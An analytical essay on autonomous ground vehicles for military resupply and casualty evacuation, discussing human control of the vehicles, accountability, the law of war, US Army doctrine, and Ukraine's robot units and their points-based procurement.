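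They argue that a vehicle that needs constant supervision depends on a communications link that the enemy can attack, and that human approval slows decisions software could make quickly. They also argue that armies already assign responsibility through command, so armies know how to hold someone accountable for a task that somebody else carries out.

The most convincing argument for autonomy in supply vehicles is that they can lose the link to their operator, since jamming is routine in Ukraine. Speed is a weaker argument, because a supply run lasts hours and a vehicle that waits 30 seconds for an answer usually loses very little.

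The contrast between command and control is also less sharp than the paper suggests. The paper defines meaningful human control as direct oversight with the ability to intervene, but two of its four conditions concern testing and accountability, which don't need a live link. Firlej and Taeihagh's distinction between direct and indirect control fits better. A commander who sets limits on a well-tested vehicle still has indirect control after the signal is lost.

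### A fictional evacuation

Hepworth and colleagues illustrate the idea with an invented story. An explosive drone hits an armoured vehicle and leaves a soldier unconscious and bleeding. A medic controls the bleeding, but the soldier needs immediate surgery. Enemy air defences make a helicopter too risky, so the commander turns to a self-driving vehicle. The soldier's vital signs appear on the medic's tablet and on the vehicle's console.

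The vehicle offers three routes. The fastest crosses open ground, the slowest is well hidden but could drain the battery, and the third runs partly under trees. The commander chooses the partly covered route and gives a spoken order to put concealment ahead of speed. The vehicle must report immediately if its risk of detection rises above the normal limit. If a change of route adds more than 5 percent to the expected travel time, it must notify the commander and recommend what to do. The vehicle then repeats the main points back, as a soldier would.

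On the way, the vehicle slows down because it is raising more dust than expected. This adds 2 to 3 percent to the trip, and the commander agrees. Then a fallen tree blocks the track. The only suitable detour adds 7 percent, so the vehicle sends the commander a message, but it doesn't arrive. The vehicle takes the detour anyway. Partway through the detour, the commander receives the notification, approves the detour and tells the vehicle to continue the mission, and the soldier reaches the surgeons.

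Little time is at stake. If the planned trip took an hour, the limit was three minutes and the detour added about four. With the slowdown, the vehicle would arrive five or six minutes late.

The order doesn't make clear whether "notify me with a recommendation" means the vehicle must wait for an answer. The paper calls the detour "originally unapproved", which implies that the vehicle should have waited, but a vehicle following the words literally could send its recommendation and drive on. The order also doesn't cover what to do if the message fails, which a unit near the front should expect on almost every trip.

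A human driver would probably fill both gaps sensibly, and the story assumes that the machine would too.

### Can a machine hold intent?

In Australian doctrine, a commander's intent is a clear, concise statement of an operation's purpose, method and end state. Software can store all three. For example, a route planner can represent "prioritise concealment over speed" by penalising exposed ground more heavily than delay. Current language models could turn a spoken order into such settings.

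Software can store the order more easily than it can represent the reason for it. Suppose the soldier's blood pressure collapses halfway through the trip. The order to put concealment first still stands, but the commander gave it when the soldier was stable. A human driver would realize that the trip fails if the soldier dies, however well hidden the vehicle is. The software would account for this only if its designers had made the choice of route depend on the patient's condition and given that condition the right weight.

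Bunker (2020) answered "yes and no" on whether machines can follow a commander's intent, share understanding, carry out mission orders or use initiative. Hepworth and colleagues later answered yes on all four, with qualifications for understanding and initiative. Both agree that a machine can't take part in mutual trust, because it doesn't trust the commander back.

The evidence for these upgrades is weak. The paper relies heavily on its own story, in which the vehicle understands the order because the writers decided it would. The paper also concedes that researchers have not measured, formalised or even defined machine understanding in this setting. Until they do, "yes" can only mean that a machine might behave as if it understood in the situations tested.

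Soldiers could easily misjudge how much an autonomous vehicle understands. The paper describes a supply vehicle that always stays close to the platoon sergeant because a quirk in its software makes it favour familiar data when choosing which beacon to follow. The platoon might conclude that the vehicle has bonded with the sergeant, like a military dog. Soldiers who see loyalty in that behaviour may also assume the vehicle has an understanding that it lacks.

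An army could test the vehicle without settling what understanding is. It could write 300 evacuation problems, each with a commander's intent, give them to the software and to several experienced sergeants, and compare their choices. The worst disagreements would matter more than the average rate of agreement. If the software's choices matched the sergeants' in 297 cases but it chose a route through a crowded market in the other three, a commander would need to know that before trusting it with a casualty.

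### Is later approval control?

Approval is a form of control only if a refusal could still change what happens. In the story, the commander's reply arrives partway through the detour, so the vehicle could still have turned back, though it would have lost time. If the message had arrived after the vehicle reached the surgeons, the commander could only have reviewed a finished trip.

A review is still useful for learning and discipline, but knowing the result biases it. The commander in the story approves a detour that is going well. If the vehicle had hit a mine on the same detour, the commander might have called it disobedience, although the decision would have been no better or worse given the information available at the tree.

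The story would be stronger if the commander had approved such a detour in advance. The order could have said: "If you can't reach me for two minutes, take any covered route that adds up to 15 percent to the trip. Beyond that, stop under cover away from houses and keep calling." The vehicle would have acted the same way, but with permission. This is closer to meaningful human command as Devitt originally proposed it in 2023. Devitt modeled the idea on medical directives, in which patients record what doctors should do if they can no longer speak for themselves.

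Hepworth and colleagues go further and let the vehicle relax some limits when it loses contact. Directive 3000.09, by contrast, requires weapons to stop or request help when they can't stay within their limits. The difference makes sense because breaking off an attack is usually the safer choice, while stopping an ambulance may kill the patient.

Relaxing limits after a lost signal is a serious risk, though, because an enemy can jam the link to make the vehicle exceed what its commander allowed. Commanders should therefore separate limits that protect the mission from limits that protect other people. A vehicle that has lost its signal might reasonably exceed a limit on travel time, but it should never be allowed to drive through a schoolyard for that reason.

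### Four decisions an unarmed vehicle can face

If a vehicle carrying a wounded soldier loses contact with its operator, whether it should drive on or wait depends on the injury and on how long the link is likely to be down. Suppose each ten minutes of delay adds 1 percentage point to the soldier's risk of dying, while driving on without supervision adds 3 points. Waiting is worthwhile only if the signal returns within half an hour. Before departure, a commander and a medic can use such estimates to set a maximum waiting time, which could be much longer for a soldier with a broken ankle and might be zero for one with internal bleeding.

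The wounded soldier may also be able to decide. If the link fails, a conscious casualty is the only person who can still control the vehicle, and two large buttons, one to stop and one to continue, would be cheap to fit. Pain, drugs or concussion may impair the soldier's judgement, so the buttons shouldn't override every other safeguard. But a conscious soldier should have at least as much control over the trip as the software.

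A person should decide whether a vehicle may leave the road near civilians. A planner that scores ground by slope and roughness may route the vehicle through a flat garden to avoid a cratered road. Those scores don't account for a family growing food there or children playing nearby. Before departure, someone should mark homes, schools and gardens as closed areas, and the vehicle should stop when every remaining path crosses one. A person who can see the place could then make an exception.

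Even a parked vehicle can endanger civilians. A carrier full of ammunition is a lawful target, and software trained to hide from drones might choose a barn beside an occupied house. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which binds Ukraine and Russia but not the United States, requires armies to take constant care to spare civilians and, as far as feasible, to avoid placing military targets in or near densely populated areas. Anyone who orders a vehicle to "wait under cover" therefore needs to specify which kinds of cover are allowed.

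**Abandoning the load.** A carrier stuck in mud could free itself by dropping 200 kg. If the load is water, software could make that choice under rules set in advance, since the main consequence is another trip. If it is ammunition, a person should approve the drop and record the location, because enemy soldiers might collect it or a child might find it. Software should have no option to unload a casualty, even if doing so would save battery power or free the tracks.

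The commander should decide each time whether to use a vehicle as a decoy, as soldiers did with one carrier in the 82nd Airborne's trial. This is usually lawful, because the law of war allows ordinary deception. But a decoy draws fire toward a particular place, and only someone who knows where nearby troops and civilians are can judge whether that is acceptable.

Route-planning software could also use a vehicle as a decoy without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose the software plans routes for five vehicles to minimise the total value of what the enemy destroys. It may learn to send the emptiest vehicle first along the most exposed road, because drones that attack that vehicle do not attack the others. If a family lives beside the road, the plan draws fire toward them to protect cargo such as batteries. Commanders need to see why the plan uses the exposed road, as well as the plan itself.

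### Who answers when someone gets hurt

Suppose a jammed carrier leaves the road to avoid a wreck, crosses a yard and injures the person who lives there. Several people's decisions contributed to the accident.

| Person | Could answer for | Would have a good defence if |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Ignoring a warning or choosing the wrong lost-link setting | The setting followed orders and the link was down |
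| Commander | Choosing a route past the house or setting loose limits | The route and limits were reasonable given what the commander knew |
| Approving official | Accepting the risk on thin or outdated evidence | The tests covered similar places and the same software |
| Maker | Hiding a known fault or changing the software without telling the army | The army used the vehicle outside its approved operating conditions |

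Hepworth and colleagues reject the idea that autonomy creates a gap in accountability, because people always decide to design, approve and send the machine. People do make those decisions, but they may all have made them without fault. All four people in the table could have a good defence for the resident's injury. This can also happen when the brakes fail on an ordinary truck. In such cases the state should compensate the victim without waiting to find someone to punish.

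One alternative to individual accountability is to hold the whole military unit accountable. This could help a unit learn from an accident, but it could also let each person pass the blame to someone else. Courts punish individuals, and an officer whose name is on the order has a stronger reason to check it than one who shares responsibility with 600 others.

International criminal law doesn't fully close this accountability gap. It can hold commanders responsible if they knew, or should have known, about their subordinates' crimes and failed to act. A vehicle can't commit a crime, so prosecutors would have to show that the commander's own order was criminal. Choosing a route carelessly would seldom meet that standard, though an army could still discipline the commander for it.

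In the United States, under the Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a supplier of military equipment can avoid liability for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned of dangers it knew about and the government didn't. This protection may fit commercial driving software poorly, because when the Army buys an existing product, it may never have approved precise specifications for how the software recognises a person or a garden.

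Good records would make these cases easier to settle. Before each trip, the system could log the software version, the closed areas, the lost-link setting and the name of the person who chose each one. During the trip, it could save what the sensors detected and why the planner rejected other routes. Investigators could then tell whether the operator forgot to mark the yard or the software failed to apply the mark.

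### Evacuating the wounded without a medic

The First Geneva Convention of 1949 requires armies to take all possible measures, without delay, to collect the wounded and ensure adequate care. It also forbids wilfully leaving them without medical help. The convention doesn't require a medic in every vehicle, and its drafters weren't thinking of driverless vehicles.

A commander who sends a casualty alone because no medic could survive the trip is probably respecting these duties. The commander's case is weaker if a medic could have gone safely but was kept back for other work. In the fictional evacuation, the tablet could show the medic that the casualty had started bleeding again, but nobody on board could tighten a tourniquet. In the area without a signal, the medic wouldn't have known about the bleeding. The medic should therefore judge whether the casualty can survive the trip unattended,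 and tell the commander before the commander chooses the vehicle.

The convention also protects transports of the wounded from enemy attack, just as it protects mobile medical units. The First Additional Protocol defines a medical transport as one assigned exclusively to medical transportation and under the control of a competent authority. "Control" here means authority over the vehicle's use, not steering, so a driverless vehicle could qualify.

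The word "exclusively" is the larger obstacle for supply robots. The assignment can be temporary, so a robot that delivers ammunition in the morning, when it is a lawful target, could in principle become a medical transport for the trip back. It would then have to carry only the wounded and medical equipment, and adding a broken mortar to the load would undermine its claim to protection.

The enemy also has to recognise that the robot is now carrying wounded soldiers. A drone pilot who attacked it in the morning sees the same machine in the afternoon. The crew could uncover a red cross for the return trip, but the pilot may suspect a trick or may not see it in the dark. A wounded soldier who has stopped fighting is legally protected in any vehicle, but that protection provides little practical safety inside a closed capsule that looks like cargo.

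Using one model for every job makes this worse. Displaying a red cross on a decoy would be unlawful, and if soldiers used it to kill or capture enemies, it could be a war crime. Enemy pilots learn even from unmarked decoys that a robot's capsule may be empty. Adding a gun creates another problem, because the protocol allows medical staff only light individual weapons to defend themselves and their patients. A mounted machine gun doesn't fit that description, and it is unclear whether a gun that can only shoot down drones would.

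An army that wants legal protection for its evacuation robots would do best to keep a few solely for medical work, mark them clearly and give them a distinctive shape. A unit with only two robots can rarely spare one for this, so it will probably keep using the same unmarked vehicle for ammunition and casualties, and will have to rely on fog, darkness and armour to protect the wounded.

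## Doctrine: how units are organised to use the vehicles

Doctrine covers how many vehicles a unit gets, who owns them and what crews do when something goes wrong on the road. The US Army has not settled these questions for driverless supply. Numbers matter because a unit with two robots has to use both for everything, while a brigade with twenty could keep a few for casualties and still deliver ammunition. Ukraine formed its robot units before settling its doctrine, and Bidochko notes that it is succeeding on the battlefield well before it has standard tactics for using robots in large numbers.

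### From a trial to a manual

In the US Army, a new way of working usually becomes official in four stages:

1. **Experiment.** A unit tries the equipment in training. Since 2024 an initiative called Transforming in Contact has given this job to ordinary operational units. The 82nd Airborne's 3rd Brigade began its March 2026 exercise at Fort Polk under it, according to Clark (2026), in *JRTC 26-05 Tranformation in Contact*.
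2. **Unit procedures.** The soldiers write down what worked, such as who may stop a vehicle and how to load it.
3. **Manuals.** Specialist schools write detailed guides to techniques, and a doctrine office at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, writes the broader field manuals.
4. **Organisation and training.** The Army changes the people and equipment that each unit is entitled to, and schools change their courses.

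The stages often overlap. The Army was piloting the leaders' course at Fort Benning in February 2026 while it was still finishing its manual on small drones. The Army's new autonomy office plans to work on doctrine, organisation and training while still building prototypes, according to the U.S. Army's *CPE Mission Autonomy Overview* (2026). The office's team for resupply and casualty evacuation works with the 25th Infantry Division.

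The U.S. Army's *Army adapts doctrine force-wide, integrating drone lessons to achieve ‘drone dominance’* (2026) describes this as learning by doing. It replaces a process that took years, and it should keep manuals closer to what soldiers do. But units may develop different habits in the meantime, so a soldier who moves to another brigade would have to relearn how to stop the vehicle.

The same article lists several manuals that the Army revised or was preparing in 2025 and 2026. The joint guide for convoy commanders is also close to a new edition, according to ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Tactical Convoy Operations* (2021).

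| Manual | Status | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| FM 3-0 | Updated March 2025 | How the Army fights, with new rules on drones and constant observation |
| ATP 4-01.45 | Draft ready for signature, November 2025 | Convoys: gun trucks, roadside bombs, drones and battle drills |
| ATP 3-90.51 | Nearly finished, March 2026 | Tactical use of small drones |
| ATP 3-01.81 | Under revision, March 2026 | Defence against small drones |

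None of the four is mainly about driverless supply, but a new rule in FM 3-0 affects it. Units should "make contact with sensors, unmanned systems, or the smallest element possible". A leader-follower convoy does nearly the opposite, because its only crew rides in the first truck and reaches a mine or an ambush before the driverless trucks do. A convoy could follow the rule by sending a drone or a small robot ahead of the crew.

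### What would change in ATP 4-11

ATP 4-11 is the U.S. Army's manual for truck units. The 2013 edition, *Army Techniques Publication ATP 4-11 Army Motor Transport Operations*, has chapters on the principles of motor transport, operations and the units. Its appendices cover subjects such as planning road movements, communications and preventive maintenance.

Johnson and colleagues report that a field team at the Fort Polk leader-follower trial collected data on how the manual would have to change and whether soldiers would need new kinds of training. The table compares common convoy practice with what a convoy with few people aboard would probably need.

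| Subject | Crew in every truck | One crew leading several trucks |
|---|---|---|
| Crewing | Two soldiers per truck | Two or three in the lead vehicle; a fresh crew takes over when the trucks return |
| Security | Armed soldiers in each cab watch the roadside | Escorts, cameras and drones do the watching |
| Halts | Each crew gets out and checks the ground around its truck | A few soldiers check every truck, or the convoy halts less often |
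| Breakdowns | The crew reports the fault and helps attach a tow | Someone walks back to the truck, and the trucks behind need another way past |
| Ambush | Each driver gets out of the area | The followers need a path, even if the enemy has destroyed the lead truck |

Ambush is the hardest of these. Crews usually try to drive out of the danger area, and each driver can swerve around a burning truck. Followers that repeat the leader's path have no path to follow beyond the point where the leader stopped. The manual would have to specify who takes over and from where. A second crew in the last truck could reverse the convoy or lead it out another way, but this would put two more soldiers at risk.

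The appendices would also change. Planners need to know how much road a convoy takes up, which depends on the gap the software keeps between vehicles. Daily maintenance would include cleaning and checking the sensors.

The Army closed the programme in 2023, and its transport officers have written little about driverless trucks since. *Beyond the Convoy* (Tisdale, 2025) proposes reforms to transport doctrine and asks only at the end what role leader-follower systems could play. *Modernizing Army Motor Transport Operations for Contested Logistics* (Griffith, 2026) does not mention them, although Griffith is the transport officer of the 3rd Infantry Division, whose soldiers were supposed to receive prototypes of the replacement trucks.

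### Who guards a convoy with few soldiers in it

Ten crewed trucks carry twenty soldiers, who can all shoot back or stand guard. Johnson and colleagues described a long-term goal in which an armed vehicle with a driver, a commander and a gunner leads nine uncrewed trucks. At the spacing used in the earlier convoy example, the ten vehicles would stretch about 200 m when stopped. If the driver stays at the wheel and the gunner at the gun, the commander has to check all nine trucks alone, and someone could put a bomb under the last one or steal from it.

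The Army could add gun trucks, but their crews would put back some of the people it has just removed. This may still be worthwhile, since gun trucks usually have more armour and better weapons than supply trucks. But they are a response to ambushes and roadside bombs, and are less useful against small drones.

Russian drones destroy most of the ground robots lost in Ukraine, according to Rivero's Modern War Institute article. Rivero proposes a "robotic strike group" in which one vehicle carries the load, a second jams drones and launches its own small aircraft, and a third shoots drones down. The sources Rivero cites include no army test of all three together. The group would also need three vehicles to move each load, so a brigade with twenty could send out only six loads at a time.

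In a simulated exercise that Tisdale describes, the 1st Armored Division tried to avoid detection by changing radio frequencies often, ordering radio blackouts and moving its supply hubs soon after using them. A blackout would cause problems for a leader-follower convoy unless the followers could track the truck ahead by sight.

Griffith would hide supplies in ordinary traffic by hiring local commercial trucks, which attract less attention than a line of military vehicles. A driverless Army truck covered in sensors is more conspicuous than a hired truck. But hiring trucks shifts the danger to civilian drivers and makes it harder for the enemy to tell civilians from soldiers, problems Griffith recognises in asking for a legal and ethical review. Driverless trucks seem the better choice on roads where the enemy is likely to attack, and hired ones where the main problem is a shortage of trucks.

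### Three possible owners

The US Army could give supply robots to the brigade support battalion, to the front-line battalions or to a dedicated robot unit.

| Owner | Main advantage | Main disadvantage |
|---|---|---|
| Brigade support battalion | Vehicles go where the need is greatest; mechanics and drivers are already there | A platoon has to ask for a vehicle and wait |
| Front-line battalions | A vehicle is close by when someone is wounded | Few spares and mechanics, and soldiers have other jobs |
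| Dedicated robot unit | Operators practise constantly and share lessons quickly | Less familiar with the troops it supplies |

Splitting a small fleet makes breakdowns more serious. If each vehicle is out of action a quarter of the time, a company with one vehicle has none available one day in four. With two vehicles, that falls to one day in sixteen, assuming they fail independently. A brigade pool would almost always have a vehicle to send, though it might arrive too late for a casualty.

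The Army's Infantry Last Tactical Mile project gives the vehicle to the infantry, but Dibernardo and Rowland, in their Modern War Institute article on the 82nd Airborne's trial, want the Army to start with support battalions and expand from there. Dibernardo serves in a support battalion, but the argument is sensible because these battalions make deliveries every day, so their soldiers would use the vehicles often enough to find out what goes wrong.

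The two plans can be combined if the vehicles have different jobs. A support battalion could run the larger carriers up to the last covered point, and an infantry company could keep one or two small ones to carry supplies the rest of the way and evacuate casualties. The company would still need the support battalion's mechanics.

### Four vehicles or twenty

Dibernardo and Rowland argue that four vehicles were enough to prove the concept but not to show what happens when a brigade relies on them. Four can take over a few tasks, while twenty could support several units at once, make regular deliveries and let leaders compare ways of organising them. They therefore expect the benefit to grow faster than the number of vehicles, although they don't claim that twenty is the right number for every brigade.

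A rough calculation shows how that could happen. By James's figures, an infantry company needs two ULTRA loads of food and water a day, so a brigade with nine such companies needs 18. Four vehicles making two trips a day deliver eight, so the support battalion still has to send trucks and drivers on the same routes. Twenty vehicles, with a quarter under repair, could deliver 30. The battalion could then stop sending crews on those routes and use the remaining 12 loads for ammunition and batteries.

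The benefit could also shrink as the fleet grows. Soldiers probably gave the first four vehicles the most suitable jobs, and the next sixteen would have to work on worse ground. At the earlier estimate of six vehicles per supervisor, fifteen working vehicles would need three supervisors on every shift. The vehicles would also compete for radio frequencies and mechanics.

Losses are a larger problem. Twenty vehicles may be enough for the brigade to learn from, but far too few for combat. If it lost one a day, which a member of the Da Vinci Wolves considered a good rate for a Ukrainian brigade, all twenty would be gone in less than three weeks. The 82nd Airborne's measured savings came from an exercise in which drones could not destroy anything.

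The Army could test Dibernardo and Rowland's argument by giving three similar brigades four, twelve and twenty vehicles respectively and comparing how many soldiers each still needs on the road. The argument holds if twenty vehicles free more than five times as many soldiers as four do.

### Ukraine's robot units and Delta

Ukraine uses all three kinds of ownership. In June 2024 it created the Unmanned Systems Forces, a separate command for aerial, naval and ground systems. Many brigades also have robot companies inside unmanned systems battalions, and Rivero reports that these include workshops of ten to twelve people. The 3rd Assault Brigade has a battalion for ground robots. About 95% of its robot tasks are supply or evacuation, according to Bidochko.

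The units that use robots most vary in structure. In *Over 9 000 frontline missions in March*, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence ranks units by the points they earned from robot missions. The 3rd Assault Brigade came first, a medical battalion second, and a single unmanned systems company third. The ranking uses total points, which favours large units, so the company's third place is more impressive.

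These units all use the Delta software to plan and log supply and evacuation runs. After staff verify a run, the software produces a report and calculates the unit's points. ArmyInform's *DELTA expands* (2026) reports that 82 units joined in two weeks of December 2025 and logged 4,300 supply missions.

Officers in the Third Army Corps told Bidochko that ground robots cut paperwork and let junior officers decide how to carry out a commander's intent. A shared live picture lets an officer coordinate units directly instead of waiting for approval to travel up and down the chain of command. Much of that benefit probably comes from the software, in which case an army could get it with ordinary trucks too.

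### What the points encourage

Units spend their points in an online shop called Brave1 Market. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says in *DELTA expands mission reporting and result tracking for ground robotic systems* that an evacuation earns 70 to 120 points per wounded soldier, depending on difficulty. Petrov reports in *Brave1 details evolving “ePoints” systems for decentralised procurement* that an enemy casualty earns 12 points and a destroyed tank earns 40. At those rates, evacuating one wounded soldier earns as many points as about six to ten enemy casualties, or two to three destroyed tanks. The two sets of figures may come from different dates.

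Censor.NET's *More than 181,000 drones, UGVs, EW systems and other equipment delivered* (2026) reports that orders through the system were worth 14 billion hryvnias in 2026. That is about 77,000 hryvnias an item (roughly $1,800), well below the price of a ground robot, so most of the orders must have been for small drones and other cheap equipment. Units can also buy ground robots with points earned by destroying targets, according to UNITED24 Media's *Brave1 Market Lets Ukrainian Troops Trade Combat Points for Unmanned Ground Vehicles*, so good drone pilots can earn supply robots for their brigade.

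The reward points encourage soldiers to report what they did, direct robots to units that use them, and let a unit choose the model that suits its ground without waiting for headquarters. The number of units using ground robots rose from 67 in November 2025 to 167 in March 2026. The points probably contributed to this increase, although some of those units may have been using robots before they had a reason to report it.

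The same rewards can disadvantage the units that most need help. A unit in a quiet sector might complete 90 of 100 supply runs, while one under heavy attack completes 20. If every completed run earned the same, the first unit would earn four and a half times as many points and could buy more robots, even though the second would be losing them faster. Petrov reports that two units earned 18 percent of all points in one month, apparently mostly for attacks on the enemy.

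Points may also discourage persistence. The rescue of the soldier trapped for 33 days took seven robots. At today's rates it would earn at most 120 points, the same as a difficult rescue that succeeded on the first attempt. Commanders are unlikely to abandon a soldier over points, but the incentive could affect less urgent jobs. If only robot evacuations earn points, a unit might also be tempted to send a slow robot when an armoured ambulance could get through.

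The ministry's difficulty scale for evacuations is a partial remedy, and the ministry could use a similar scale for supply runs. It could also give every front-line brigade a basic number of robots and let units use points only to get extra ones. If units could log failed runs without a penalty, the army would learn which routes and models fail.

Verification doesn't solve every counting problem. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*, notes that the General Staff's total is lower, at 3,213, even though it goes back to 2022. One total may include damaged robots or count the same robot twice. If one army can have two such different totals for wrecked robots, it also needs to define a completed delivery clearly before it pays for one.

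### When to accept losing a vehicle

A commander can estimate the price of a delivery from the chance that a trip succeeds. If every failed trip destroys the robot, the average loss is:

**robots lost per successful delivery = chance of failure ÷ chance of success**

| Chance that a trip succeeds | Robots lost per delivery | Cost at $15,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | 0.25 | $3,750 |
| 50 percent | 1 | $15,000 |
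| 20 percent | 4 | $60,000 |

Even $60,000 is a small price for a soldier's life, and most commanders would spend it to deliver water if the alternative was sending people. Whether other robots are available matters more. A Ukrainian brigade with fifty robots can lose four on one delivery, but an American brigade with four would lose its whole fleet, and soldiers would have to carry the next load.

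Robot losses may already be forcing Russia to use troops and armoured vehicles for supply runs again. Vivdych reports this as a Ukrainian claim, and it deserves some caution because Ukraine is describing its enemy. But it is what one would expect when an army loses robots faster than it replaces them.

A commander could decide before the first trip how many robots to risk. For routine supplies, the unit might stop after two losses on one route, because the enemy is probably watching it. To evacuate a casualty, the unit might keep sending robots for as long as it has them and the soldier is alive, but change the route or wait for fog after each failure. Ukraine has largely accepted higher losses in return for light, mobile robots that it can replace quickly. An army that buys fewer, more expensive vehicles can't simply copy that choice.

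### How far Ukraine's methods transfer

Ukraine's robots work mainly on a front that moves slowly, so crews drive the same routes repeatedly and learn where the craters and dead spots are. Software can also use familiar routes. Mukhina (2026), in *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map*, describes a robot that drove almost 20 km with no one steering, along a route soldiers had already scanned. Its crew was free to watch for mines and drones.

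Such a map takes time to make and loses its value when the front moves. In the 1st Armored Division's exercise, the fighting shifted from north-south to east-west, and the planned supply routes became useless almost overnight. Robots that depended on scanned routes would have needed new scans of ground that the enemy might still hold. Vehicles that find their own way, such as ULTRA, suit such battles better, if they can cope with the terrain.

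Some evidence suggests that robots can support an advance. EconoTimes' *Ukraine Commander Says Robots Handled About 80% of Frontline Logistics* (2026) quotes a battalion commander on the Third Army Corps, which says it regained 277 square kilometres in an offensive, Operation Vivaldi. Along a 30 km front, that would be an advance of about 9 km, within reach of the corps' existing workshops and depots. The 80 percent figure in the title may not describe the offensive. Robots may keep up with a short advance, but this is weak evidence of whether they could support a division that moves 100 km in a few days.

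An army fighting overseas would find it harder to replace lost vehicles than Ukraine does, even if the front is static. Ukraine ordered more than 22,000 ground robots between January and July 2026, or about 100 a day, according to UNITED24 Media's *US Military Invests $115 Million in Ground Robots* (2026). Many come from factories within a day's drive of the front. An American brigade that lost one vehicle a day and received a shipment every 60 days would have to bring 60 spares, three times the fleet that Dibernardo and Rowland propose. It would also have to bring its own communications links, because it couldn't count on the host country's networks.

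The repair team is easier to move, since a workshop of a dozen people is small for a brigade. Rivero describes a Lithuanian repair vehicle that costs about $36,000 and carries two technicians, a 3D printer and welding equipment for two days of independent work. American bomb-disposal teams in Iraq and Afghanistan, by contrast, sent broken robots back to the makers in Massachusetts. The workshop would still depend on shipments of motors and batteries, the parts that fail most often, because a printer can't make them.

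Bidochko argues that other armies should copy the system behind the robots: common standards, shared data, trained operators, forward repair, and purchases tied to verified use. Most of this does not depend on a static front. The US Army could log every run, including failures, and let its workshops modify vehicles, even if it did not adopt the points system. Connecting different makers' vehicles to one system would be harder, because large American suppliers already have their own systems, whereas Ukraine built Delta from scratch.

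The armies of NATO's smaller eastern members are probably best placed to copy Ukraine more fully. They have few soldiers to spare and would fight on their own territory, with their own roads, repair shops and civilian networks close behind them. They could also scan likely supply routes in peacetime. Bidochko wants these countries to add robotic resupply to their doctrine promptly, and the case is stronger for them than for an American brigade that must first cross an ocean.
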